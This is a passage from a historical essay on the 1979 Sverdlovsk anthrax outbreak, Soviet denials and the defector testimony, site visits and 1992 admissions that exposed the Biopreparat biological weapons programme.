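| Lymph nodes | Inflammation mainly in the abdomen | Damage in the chest throughout, abdominal inflammation in 9 of 42 |

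The first human patients fell ill a day before the first confirmed animal deaths, but vets reported anthrax before doctors did, which had seemed to support the Soviet account. Vets in the region saw the disease every year and recognised it quickly, while the doctors had not expected it and took several days to identify it.

Two records could support the Soviet account, in which animals fell ill before the people who ate their meat. Documents mention the forced slaughter of a sheep in the village of Rudniy on 28 March and the death of another in Abramovo on 3 April. The researchers found no diagnosis of anthrax for either. Even if the first sheep had anthrax, one case five days before the release would not be surprising where the disease was endemic, and one sheep could hardly have supplied meat to dozens of victims along a line 4 km long.

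The villages provide the most direct test of whether infected animals caused the epidemic, because the people who owned, slaughtered and cooked them ran the greatest risk. The owners of six of the sheep that died in Abramovo told interviewers they knew of no human case in the village. In Bolshoye Sedelnikovo, another of the six villages, Alexandra Sankova told CBS News that officials confined her, her husband and their nine children to the house for a month after their ram died of anthrax. If she remembered correctly, the Soviet foreign ministry's 1980 assurance that there had been no quarantine was also false.

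The meat account could explain a few of these facts separately. Meat sales at the ceramics factory might explain why so many of its workers fell ill, but not why the reservists and residents of Compound 32 did too, or why the affected farms lay downwind of all of them.

### Cases near the source, late cases and missing children

In September 1992 critics in the Russian press argued that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more illness close to the compound than farther away. Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the Russian defence ministry, said in a 1998 interview that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that the tank division next door had only two fatal cases. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, quotes the interview.

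The compensation list contradicts him, since it includes five residents of Compound 19 and five of Compound 32. Meselson and colleagues also explained that the number of cases need not fall steeply with distance, because a cloud thins as it drifts but also spreads wider and reaches more people. The researchers did not know exactly where people in the two compounds had been that Monday. They conducted no interviews inside Compound 19 and had no information about how many of its staff were vaccinated against anthrax. The number of cases in Compound 19 was therefore consistent with a leak but could not have proved one.

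Yevstigneyev also objected that after a single release, "two or three days and everyone would be finished". American analysts had made a similar mistake in 1980. Counting from 2 April, the researchers found that the most common incubation period was nine to ten days and the longest was 43 days. The number of fatal cases also fell steadily from week to week, as expected after a single exposure. Repeated leaks would probably have produced new peaks, and spores stirred up from the ground were unlikely to have caused many infections.

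A later paper, *Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax*, uses only 30 patients with confirmed autopsies and known dates of illness. They fell ill between 5 and 40 days after 2 April, with a median of 13 days. The paper follows an Institute of Medicine committee that had doubted reports of incubation periods as short as two days. If the committee was right, some patients recorded as falling ill on 4 April may have become ill later, or may have had another illness first. In 2025 *Mechanistic within-host mathematical model of inhalational anthrax* used the same 30 cases. Both papers assume the 2 April date, so they show that long delays are plausible but do not independently confirm the date.

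The ages of the victims remain unexplained. No man among the 77 patients was younger than 24 and only two women were under 40, although the strip contained schools and nothing suggests that the district lacked children. Meselson and colleagues suggested that few young people may have been in the path of the cloud, or that older people may be more susceptible. Epidemics of inhalational anthrax in Russian villages early in the twentieth century had also largely spared the young, which favours the second explanation. Smoking might have contributed among the men, since about 60 percent of the 33 for whom there was information smoked moderately or heavily, but it cannot account for the women, none of whom reportedly smoked.

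The absence of children among the victims is a weakness in the airborne explanation, but it does not support the claim that infected meat caused the outbreak. Children eat the same meals as their parents, so infected meat should have made some of them ill too.

### One strain or several

Bacterial DNA in the victims' tissue raised a new objection. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1998) reports finding the anthrax bacterium's genes in tissue from all 11 victims examined. The paper also examines a stretch of the bacterium's DNA used to sort known strains into five categories. A single strain belongs to only one category, but the samples contained DNA from at least four.

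Yevstigneyev seized on the result, asking how a single exploding bomb could have released four strains, but the field study had not claimed there was an explosion. Several strains would also have undermined the Soviet explanation, which relied on a single strain. A laboratory might keep several cultures, while one contaminated batch of feed would more likely contain only one. Vaccination may also have complicated the results, since tissue from one victim's injection site contained mainly DNA from the vaccine.

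Later work made it less likely that there had been many strains. In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008) found a rare genetic marker in one well-preserved sample. Only three of the hundreds of other isolates they checked had it. They then tested 12 more samples from Sverdlovsk, and the seven that gave clear results all carried the marker. In the earlier study, one of these seven had appeared to contain several strains. The other samples that had appeared mixed contained too little usable DNA to retest, so the researchers could establish a dominant strain but could not rule out others.

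By 2016 researchers could reconstruct most of the bacterium's genome from the old tissue, which the pathologists had let them take to the United States (Medical Xpress, 2016). *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) used samples from two victims. Barely 1 percent of the DNA the researchers sequenced came from the bacterium, and the rest was mostly human. They found no mixture of strains in either victim, but neither had shown one in 1998.

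Researchers compared the Sverdlovsk strain's genome with those of 193 other strains and found that its closest relatives were two vaccine strains from Asia. Most of the wider group came from animals that had died of anthrax in Eastern Europe. The researchers found no sign of genetic engineering or antibiotic resistance. This fitted claims that Soviet weapons makers used a strain taken from a wild rodent in Kirov in the 1950s.

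The genome shows that the Sverdlovsk deaths did not come from the engineered microbes that Ovchinnikov had promised the leadership. It does little to settle the older argument about meat, because a wild strain could equally have come from a sick sheep. It also does not distinguish a weapons plant from a vaccine laboratory, since either might keep an ordinary virulent strain. Sahl and colleagues regard their results as evidence about a weapons programme, but they rely on other historical sources for that part of their account.

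### Accounts of what went wrong

The map and the weather data could not show what had happened inside Compound 19. In 1993, Connor thought the autopsies were consistent with either an exploding weapon or a leak through the air filters of a laboratory or factory. Most later accounts attribute the release to the filters but differ on the details.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats the best-known account of the leak, in which someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran as usual for several hours. The National Security Archive attributes a similar account to people involved in the Soviet programme, who blamed maintenance staff. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, using Russian sources, describe a defect in the air-handling system of a four-storey production building. The retired general quoted in *Izvestiya*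 in 1991 blamed filters that nobody had turned on.

These accounts differ on whether a person or equipment was at fault, but in all of them unfiltered air left the building. They also fit a release confined to part of one day. They are not fully independent, however, because many writers relied on the same few insiders, including the defector Ken Alibek. No published maintenance log or accident report confirms any of them. A missing filter is the most likely cause, though the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the place and the date.

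Yevstigneyev offered another source for the spores. He said workers had burned several infected cow carcasses in a brick factory's furnace, and that spores could have escaped through the chimney. This would explain how people had inhaled them. In 1992, Meselson had asked what evidence there was that burning carcasses could release live spores. But the carcasses would have had to reach the furnace by 2 April, before any confirmed animal death. If Yevstigneyev meant the ceramics factory, the theory also wouldn't explain the patients in the two military compounds, which were upwind of it.

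He also claimed to have run a computer analysis of three possible causes: a leak from the institute, a natural epidemic, and sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute. Sabotage came out as the most likely. He gave no data that anyone else could check.

### How much escaped, and what the work was for

Investigators disagreed most sharply about the amount of anthrax released. Meselson and colleagues estimated it at between a few milligrams and just under a gram. The range was wide because scientists disagreed about how susceptible people are to the disease. American intelligence analysts thought the release must have involved pounds. William Patrick, who had spent decades in the American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his figures. Alibek's description of Compound 19 as an industrial producer of anthrax supported the analysts' view.

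The amount of anthrax released mattered because less than a gram could have come from permitted defensive work, such as vaccine tests, while many pounds would have been much harder to justify. Meselson's critics thought a low estimate gave the Soviet Union an undeserved excuse.

Both sides may have inferred too much from Meselson's estimate of how much anthrax escaped. The building held at least as much as it released, so a large release would have been strong evidence of a large stock. A small release is much weaker evidence of a small stock, because a plant making anthrax by the ton could lose a gram through a faulty vent. The estimate was therefore consistent with defensive work but did not make it the more likely explanation.

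Russian officers continued to claim that the work was defensive. Yevstigneyev said that in 1979 the laboratory had held only "a few ampoules" of anthrax for vaccine tests. That is hard to reconcile with any account of a failed filter, since bacteria in sealed ampoules do not escape through a ventilation system. He also acknowledged that a workshop at the site had once built copies of American biological bombs, which the military tested on an island in the Aral Sea. He said the copies were meant for learning how to assess an enemy attack, and that the work ended well before the epidemic.

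The inhalational cases were extraordinary, but they showed only that a military institute had released anthrax spores. Some scientists thought they also proved that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Walker told Connor that so many cases could not have occurred if the Soviet Union had been obeying it, and called them "a smoking gun". Alistair Hay, a British specialist on chemical and biological weapons, was more careful, telling Connor that the research suggested a breach and raised "a lot of suspicions".

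Meselson's claims were narrower than Walker's. In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, he said his team had found "definitive proof" of the outbreak's source. The 1994 paper ends by noting that nobody yet knew what work Compound 19 had been doing or what had caused the release. An American diplomatic official told the newspaper that the question of a treaty violation also remained open.

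In November 1992 Meselson drew up 30 questions about the outbreak. He asked what the staff of Compound 19 were doing with anthrax in the spring of 1979, for what purpose and in what quantities. He also asked for samples of the strains they used and a plan of the buildings. A Russian government committee had promised its own investigation that autumn, but the committee had published no results when the paper appeared two years later.

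## How defectors and site visits exposed the purpose of the civilian institutes

Investigators in Sverdlovsk could work from the victims' bodies and addresses and a record of the wind, but outsiders had no such accident to study at Biopreparat's institutes. Foreign governments learned what these apparently ordinary laboratories were for mainly from two senior Biopreparat scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four of the institutes and checked much of Pasechnik's account.

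### Suspicion without proof before 1989

American analysts faced the dual-use problem before the treaty existed. In a 1963 estimate, which Leitenberg quotes, they judged that the Soviet Union had an active research effort but identified no plant for mass production. They added that existing vaccine plants could supply large quantities of agents.

By the 1980s the agencies knew more about where to look. American officials had been leaking the names of suspect sites to the press for over a decade, and six of those sites later proved to belong to the civilian network. From 1984 the US government used its annual compliance reports to accuse the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in its 1986 pamphlet that it had "observed no reduction" in offensive activity since the treaty took effect, and that scientists at a number of microbiological institutes were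 capable of research on highly infectious agents. Scientists at any good public-health laboratory were also capable of such research.

Satellites could photograph an institute's buildings and fences, but a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory look much the same from above. Intercepted messages helped only if somebody discussed the work openly, and the KGB controlled communications at every institute. The National Security Archive calls the roadblocks and trucks around Compound 19 in 1979 only "possibly corroborative", and there was nothing as distinctive to see at an institute on a normal day.

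Christopher Davis, who served in British defence intelligence from 1987 to 1996, said in a Frontline television interview, *Dr. Christopher Davis*, that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed a large secret programme existed. They had "quite a lot of the bones" but little detail about weapons. Academics had attacked the agencies' earlier claims, and officials needed to be very sure before accusing the Soviet Union, which, like Britain, was a depositary of the treaty.

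Scientific exchanges did not reveal the purpose of the civilian institutes. On 6 October 1989, a delegation led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg met Soviet colleagues in Moscow to discuss biological weapons control, according to a National Academy of Sciences record (1989). The next day the Americans toured the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. Pasechnik was then running a Biopreparat institute in the same city, and he defected to Britain within weeks.

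### What Pasechnik told the British

Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, which had about 400 staff. During a business trip to France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris, and British officials flew him to England within hours. Hoffman dates the defection to late October 1989, and Davis also remembers it happening in the autumn. Some biographical accounts put the trip in the summer, but October is better supported. His name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993).

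Davis was dismayed when he read the first message about Pasechnik, because it described a programme that was at least partly strategic. He uses "strategic" for weapons that could decide a whole war by striking an enemy's population. He and his colleagues had been debating whether any Soviet weapons were only for the battlefield. Over the following months Pasechnik described a secret network that had operated across the Soviet Union since the early 1970s, and reported work on strains of plague that would resist antibiotics. Davis still could not say whether that work had succeeded, only that the Soviet scientists had made a lot of progress.

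Specialists from several fields questioned Pasechnik and wrote papers that went to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The British brought in the Americans almost at once. Davis describes the questioning only in outline, but the British weapons inspector David Kelly writes in a chapter of VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* that existing intelligence was invaluable for judging a defector's credibility. Officials could compare what Pasechnik said about a site with what they already had on file.

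According to CISSM's slides, one of his remarks also led to the rediscovery of the American disinformation operation of the 1960s and early 1970s, and to a CIA study of what Soviet leaders had believed after 1969.

Officials had good reason to believe him. He had run an institute, his information was recent, and it fitted the fragments they had collected over the years. He also named particular buildings and equipment, so a visit could have shown if he was lying. But a research director could not have seen everything, and Kelly thought Alibek, who had worked at Biopreparat's headquarters, had a better overview of the organisation.

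### How Soviet officials prepared for questions

Soviet officials had begun to worry about foreign visitors before Pasechnik defected, because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty made inspections likely. According to CISSM's slides, the Politburo was discussing biological weapons by November 1986 and set a timetable for destroying stocks and the machinery that filled weapons. The defence ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained extensions, and advanced research continued.

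Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, says in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that from about 1986 the government wanted to know whether it could open some institutes without revealing their purpose. He says many scientists and managers thought this was impossible because the sites were "clearly offensive facilities".

Alibek also tried to create a legitimate reason for the smallpox work at Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo. After smallpox was eradicated, the World Health Organization allowed only two places to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Vector was working with it anyway, so Alibek repeatedly asked the health minister to transfer the Moscow stock to Vector.

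In a note from July 1989, Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official who kept papers on the weapons industry, recorded Biopreparat's head, Yuri Kalinin, telling a Politburo commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. Kalinin said a given effect cost 2,000 dollars with conventional weapons, 800 with nuclear, 60 with chemical and one with biological. The note appears in slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). Someone who only managed pharmaceutical factories would have had no obvious reason to compare these costs, but foreign governments did not know that Kalinin had done so.

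After Pasechnik defected, staff removed special equipment from the idle production halls. Leitenberg reports that they destroyed some of it, stored the rest elsewhere, and allegedly destroyed documents too.

Katayev's papers, which Hoffman published, record an argument over how much to admit. A memorandum of 19 December 1989 noted persistent questions about Sverdlovsk and a decision to keep blaming natural causes, though it hinted that the military compound might be involved. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry circulated a slightly more open proposal to 15 people. The draft would have told the West that the accident was under investigation and offered to exchange some information.

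Defence minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later, insisting that there had been no accident and that an exchange with the Americans would contradict all Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee officials, including Katayev, complained that Karpov should not have circulated it at all. Past denials had thus given officials a reason to issue new ones, since even a small exchange of information would have invited questions about the earlier statements.

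### The private protests of 1990

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest to the Soviet foreign ministry, saying their governments had information about a large secret biological weapons programme. CISSM's slides date the protest to 15 May, but Hoffman's account is more detailed and dates the first written response inside the Kremlin to 15 May.

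At Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, responded in a letter to him. Zaikov told him that by 1985 the defence ministry had 12 "recipes and means for using them", but he gave a selective history of the programme and claimed that the Americans were doing the same work. It is unclear how much Gorbachev had known earlier. Although the letter also gave him false information, from then on he knew enough to recognise a flat denial as false.

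Two days later the US secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, during a drive to the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the Soviet military's biological institutes. Only two interpreters were in the car with them. Baker handed over a short paper, and Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check.

President George H. W. Bush spoke to Gorbachev privately at Camp David on 2 June. If Soviet documents and Gorbachev's book are reliable, Bush was hesitant and kept saying he was not sure. Thatcher was more direct on 8 June, when she told Gorbachev that she had information about weapons work and was gravely concerned. He replied that the Soviet Union apparently had "facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction". This careful answer conceded that the institutes existed and disputed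 only their purpose.

Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. Soviet officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write the reply, and on 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, calling it an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell and adding that lying was always unproductive.

The men who produced these replies could be frank with one another. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote an answer to the British and American protest, and Alibek brought it to Karpov, the official who had withdrawn the more open wording in January. Karpov reportedly told him that he knew who Alibek was and that nothing in the answer was true.

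### Why London and Washington did not accuse Moscow publicly

Bush had said nothing about Pasechnik's revelations when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, which summarises a talk by Hoffman, attributes the silence to politics. Germany's future was undecided, and Gorbachev's position at home was weakening. By the spring of 1991 he also faced Baltic demands for independence, fears of food shortages and a challenge from Boris Yeltsin. The two governments wanted other agreements with him and did not want to weaken him further.

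They also hoped that privacy would make an admission easier. Davis recalls the message as an offer to deal with the problem without publicly attacking the Soviet government. A public accusation would have made it harder for Gorbachev to back down, and might have strengthened the generals who opposed any opening.

The quiet approach had some effect. Gorbachev invited the two governments to visit Biopreparat sites, and the programme dismantled some of its weapons machinery between 1989 and 1991. Alibek calls the pressure of 1989 a starting point for that dismantling. But Moscow kept declaring to other treaty members that its work was purely defensive, and the governments that knew otherwise did not correct it in public. Their silence also spared Soviet officials public pressure that might have persuaded them to tell the truth sooner.

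### The four visits of January 1991

The parties spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the size of the team, vaccinations, recording and the boundaries of each site. They also agreed in advance which institutes the team would see. Kelly writes that the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare a cover story for each site. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side, later confirmed the deception.

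The team had at most 15 members, including interpreters and support staff, and was the first to inspect biological weapons sites. Its members spent about two weeks at four research institutes, which their governments had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. The hosts took any photographs themselves, allowed no video, and filled much of the limited time with speeches.

The Institute of Immunology at Chekhov, south of Moscow, looked civilian at first. Everyone wore civilian clothes, but Davis noticed guns on the wall of a guard room near the entrance. He thought them unusual for a research institute, though they did not prove what the scientists did there.

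Obolensk, also south of Moscow, was much larger and worked on bacteria. The visitors asked to see the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne microbes. Their hosts kept them out of parts of these areas, citing quarantine rules. Kelly considered this reason spurious, although plague can justify strict quarantine.

The team entered a large six-sided steel chamber there. The light did not work, and the hosts said the bulb had burned out or the switch was broken. When a colleague passed Davis a torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and held it for several minutes, apparently fearing that the torch was a secret sampling device. Inside, Davis saw that the inner face of a heavy double door was badly dented. He asked what had caused the dents if nobody had carried out explosive tests. His hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it fitted badly.

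At Koltsovo, the third institute, the team asked about smallpox. Technical staff admitted researching it, but senior officials then contradicted them. Davis's group waited for about an hour while the hosts telephoned around the establishment. The hosts talked about copying DNA from a variety of smallpox but denied having the virus itself. They could not satisfactorily explain its presence or the use of an aerosol chamber in research on related viruses. They presented a model of how airborne particles travel over land and towns as a study of pollution from chimneys.

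In Leningrad the team visited Pasechnik's institute. The hosts said that chambers for aerosol and explosive tests were for agricultural projects, and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. They also misrepresented the institute's work on plague. Throughout the trip the visitors could not examine documents properly, and the two sides argued over samples. Some of the staff seemed afraid that the team would hold them personally responsible under international law, which may have made even those with minor roles less likely to answer honestly.

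### What each kind of evidence showed

An inspector applying Article I had to compare each suspicious feature with a peaceful reason for it. The table uses Davis and Kelly's accounts and details about Biopreparat's management that had emerged by 1992.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity beyond civilian need | Soviet biotechnology was catching up with the West | Plausible for a single institute, much weaker for a network of some 50 establishments that also made its own equipment |
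| Aerosol test chambers | Farm research, or tests of vaccines and protective equipment | Farm research did not explain the apparent blast damage; defence could explain some chambers |
| Unusual containment | Staff needed protection from natural diseases | Good for tick-borne encephalitis, a real Soviet health problem; poor for Marburg virus, which was not |
| Military staff | Officers had useful experience, and armies need vaccines | Poor once it emerged that the managers were officers on loan from military biological sites |
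| Secrecy and refused access | Quarantine, commercial confidentiality or Soviet habit | Plausible for any one refusal, less so when the refusals protected plague laboratories and test chambers |
| Contradictory answers | Technicians misspoke, or meant smallpox DNA and not live virus | Possible for the conversation itself, but DNA work did not require an aerosol chamber |
| Testimony | A defector exaggerated to please his new hosts | Poor for the four sites, where the visits supported Pasechnik's account |

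An institute's capacity and containment mainly showed what it could do. The Soviet Union's severe need for modern medicines gave it a good reason to build large laboratories, but also made it strange to devote so much money and talent to diseases that did not threaten the population. Davis relied on this argument when an interviewer asked whether scientific curiosity could justify research on Marburg and Ebola. He answered that curiosity might explain one project, but not such a wide and expensive programme.

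The test chambers were more revealing, though defence was still a serious alternative explanation because permitted vaccine tests may also require animals to breathe in microbes. Davis says the hosts claimed a defensive purpose when they could not offer a commercial or medical one. But they often gave weaker explanations, such as farm projects and salt, which an openly defensive laboratory would hardly have needed.

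The false answers proved the hosts were hiding something, but not that it was weapons. Staff protecting the closed cover story of secret defensive research might also have lied about a chamber. The visitors' conclusion therefore depended on Pasechnik, who knew what the institutes had been ordered to produce. His information also influenced what the visitors noticed and how they interpreted it, so the visits were not a fully independent test. But they could have damaged his credibility if the buildings and equipment had not matched his descriptions.

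Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed earlier intelligence but produced no "smoking gun". There may have been none to find in laboratories prepared for the visits. A bomb filled with bacteria would have been decisive evidence, but the programme kept weapons at military sites, and the four institutes did research.

### The Soviet visit to American sites

Gorbachev's original invitation had no conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites, with a small British group observing. Leitenberg's 1996 paper dates the visit to mid-1992, but Kelly and Davis both give December 1991.

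| Site | What the Soviet team found, or why it went |
|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Working grids for weapons tests |
| Fort Detrick, Maryland | Small-scale production equipment and partly dismantled aerosol chambers |
| Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas | Old fermenters, ruined storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons |
| Salk Institute site, Swiftwater, Pennsylvania | A government contractor there made vaccines for military use |

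The Soviet side claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed weapons capability. Kelly dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. But the Soviet visitors had seen fermenters, aerosol chambers and other equipment of the kind that troubled the British and Americans at Biopreparat, so a list of equipment would not have distinguished the two countries.

The visitors got better evidence from the condition of the American equipment, much of which was derelict, and from their hosts' candour. Davis recalls that the hosts explained the old programme in more detail than even some of their own side had heard before. But as at Fort Detrick in 1972, the Americans could not show that no other site existed. Some of the visitors apparently accepted the American account, while others argued that the United States could restore its programme within months, an idea Davis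 calls nonsense.

Alibek, a member of the Soviet team, says he had strongly believed in a secret American programme until he saw the abandoned buildings, and he knew that Soviet intelligence had no other sites to suggest. The team also included men from the 15th Directorate. According to Alibek, the directorate's head, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, told these men he would dismiss them if they found no evidence of an offensive programme. Alibek reported that there was none. He left the army in January 1992 and his scientific posts in February, and went to the United States that autumn.

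### How reliable was Alibek?

Alibek knew much of what he described first-hand from his posts at Stepnogorsk and then at Biopreparat's headquarters. NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* recounts that the American government chose the weapons veteran William Patrick to question him. Patrick could recognise a technically absurd answer, but he could not use his expertise to verify an account of a conversation in the Kremlin or of the contents of a locked military store.

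Other evidence supports Alibek's account of Biopreparat itself. His memoir, *Biohazard*, puts the network at more than forty sites, close to other estimates. Pasechnik had independently described the civilian cover and the weapons research. British visitors encountered the false explanations that Alibek said he and his colleagues had prepared, and before he defected they had heard technicians at Koltsovo admit to smallpox work. His statement that the Soviet Union destroyed its stockpiles around the end of the 1980s roughly fits the Politburo's timetable.

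The most disputed claim concerns biological weapons on SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg rejects it in his CISSM slides, saying that Alibek did not mention such a weapon in his debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe it existed. According to Leitenberg, work on it began in the 1970s, not in 1988 as Alibek claimed, and stalled before completion. He adds that the only relevant test of an intercontinental missile used an older type, the SS-11. Davis, however, accepted an interviewer's description of biological warheads on such missiles as a real achievement. Leitenberg's objection is more persuasive because it addresses the particular missile, date and tests, while Davis spoke in general terms.

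Without those missiles it is harder to know whom the weapons threatened. Alibek named New York, Los Angeles and Chicago as targets, but he introduced them with "we can assume", which suggests he was guessing. The slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory list the intended targets, the means of delivery and the military doctrine as unknown.

Alibek puts the Sverdlovsk release at no more than 100 grams, which is over a hundred times Meselson's upper figure but far below the pounds that American intelligence analysts had proposed. He was not at Compound 19 when the accident happened, and he gives no measurement that would settle the earlier dispute over the amount.

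Some of his other claims came from reports he had read. Down To Earth's *Secret revealed* (1999) repeats his account of a suspected Chinese weapons laboratory, which he based on secret Soviet intelligence. He was in Moscow and could plausibly have seen such reports, but they may have been wrong. The same article reports his claim that Gorbachev ordered a vast expansion of the weapons programme. The Politburo's timetable for destroying stocks casts some doubt on that claim but doesn't disprove it, because research continued while the weapons machinery was being removed.

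Alibek later worked as a biodefence consultant in the United States, so he had a professional interest in persuading people that the threat was large. He also said there was no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but later searches of Iraq found no biological weapons. Both facts are reasons to seek other evidence for his claims about programmes he had not run, though neither discredits his account of what he saw at Biopreparat.

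The same caution applies to his figures for Soviet stocks: about 20 tons of plague at Kirov, 20 tons of smallpox at Zagorsk and hundreds of tons of anthrax made at Sverdlovsk. He acknowledged that nobody had calculated the total that way. All three sites were military institutes, and the British and American teams never gained access to them.

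## The admission of 1992, the inspection agreement that failed and the return to denial

Britain and the United States had learned from two defectors and four visits what Biopreparat was for, but they still knew little about the military institutes. Only the Russian government could give a full account of those, and early in 1992 it seemed possible that it would. Boris Yeltsin, president of a newly independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about its cause.

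### What Yeltsin admitted

At a meeting in February 1992, Yeltsin privately admitted to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC and that the Sverdlovsk deaths had followed an accident at a biological warfare installation, as the United States had alleged. According to Wampler and Blanton, he also promised to clean up the problem. He issued a decree on 4 April promising pensions to the families of the dead and another on 11 April committing Russia to the treaty. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* adds that an April decree banned offensive work.

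In an interview on 27 May, Yeltsin said publicly that he had told Bush, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." He said some of his experts had done everything they could to keep the truth from him, but that he had discovered two test sites where they were contaminating land with anthrax and watching the wild animals that went there.

Yeltsin also told an interviewer that the official conclusion in 1979 was that a dog had carried the disease, but that the KGB later "admitted that our military development was the cause". Wampler and Blanton place this remark in a later interview, while other accounts date it to 27 May as well. Yeltsin said he had gone to see the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, who telephoned the defence minister and ordered the production facilities scrapped. He said he later found that the laboratories had been moved to another region. When the interviewer asked why he had kept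 quiet for so long, he first answered that nobody had asked him. His story roughly fits the transfer of anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, but it also suited him, because it presented him as an early opponent of the work.

Zilinskas records that in 1992 Yeltsin publicly acknowledged an offensive programme that violated the treaty. The U.S. State Department (2025), in its annual report on compliance with arms control agreements, dates his confirmation of the programme to 11 April. Some accounts doubt that Yeltsin admitted anything, perhaps partly because his decrees were less clear than his spoken statements. A president can help bereaved families and promise to obey a treaty without conceding that anyone broke it.

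Yeltsin's admission about the programme is stronger evidence than his admission about the outbreak. On the programme, he spoke as head of state about work he said he had caught officials still doing. On the outbreak, he repeated what the KGB had told him, and only the later study of the victims and the wind confirmed it independently. The families gained little from either admission. Nearly ten years after the decree, they had apparently still not received the increased pensions.

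### What Russia declared to other treaty members

In 1991 the members of the BWC had agreed to add past weapons programmes to their yearly exchange of data. Each government was to use a new form to report its offensive and defensive research and development since 1 January 1946. Russia's declaration acknowledged the Soviet programme, but the State Department calls the acknowledgement incomplete. By September 1992 Russia had to promise Britain and the United States that it would clarify its declaration.

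The form covered only research and development, so a government could complete it without revealing how much agent it had produced, where it had stored it or how it had disposed of it. David Kelly, who took part in all the visits under the 1992 agreement, thought the form required too little information to show the scale of a programme or to serve as a basis for disarmament. It suited the Soviet programme particularly well because much of Biopreparat's military value lay in factories kept in reserve for wartime.

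Later declarations did not fill the gaps. The State Department complains that Russia has repeatedly reported "nothing new to declare" about its biological defence research, has supplied no evidence that it ended key activities, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. It also says Russia has never declared any of its defence ministry sites. This may be true of Russia's own declarations, but the Soviet declaration of 1987 had named five such laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk, so other governments knew that the sites existed but lacked an account of what the staff had done there.

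### The Trilateral Agreement

In August 1992 Britain and the United States received new information from a defector about violations involving Pasechnik's old institute in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad. The British foreign secretary and the American deputy secretary of state protested on 22 August, and Yeltsin ordered an inquiry. Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September. On 14 September their governments issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement.

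The statement recorded that Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed its test facilities and dissolved the defence ministry department in charge. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The three governments left the terms of access to military sites to be negotiated later. They also planned six working groups on subjects such as converting weapons plants and exchanging scientists. Of these plans, only the visits to non-military sites went ahead, because the negotiators were soon preoccupied with the rules for visiting military ones.

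The Russian inquiry into the St Petersburg institute took place that November. Its members were senior Russian academics, but the American and British officials attending as observers asked the questions while the academics watched. The academics concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. The observers left deeply frustrated by the work continuing there and by how superficial the inquiry had been.

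The visits followed over the next year and a half.

| Date | Host | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | Russia | Veterinary virology institute at Pokrov; plant at Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Russia | Plant at Omutninsk; microbiology institute at Obolensk |
| February 1994 | United States | Two Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut; the government's animal disease centre on Plum Island, New York |
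| March 1994 | United Kingdom | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

The visiting side was supposed to give 24 hours' notice and a written statement of its concerns about the site. Rules agreed in May 1993 required the hosts to brief the visitors and provide staff who could discuss past work. The rules also limited recording and sampling, and introduced "managed access", which lets a host protect secrets by restricting what inspectors see.

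Access to "any site at any time" became access to four sites per round, and the Russians and the visitors then argued over what counted as one site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, and Pokrov had an associated research institute. The Russians defined each site by its legal identity, so a laboratory a short walk away could remain closed. They would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up other sites in exchange.

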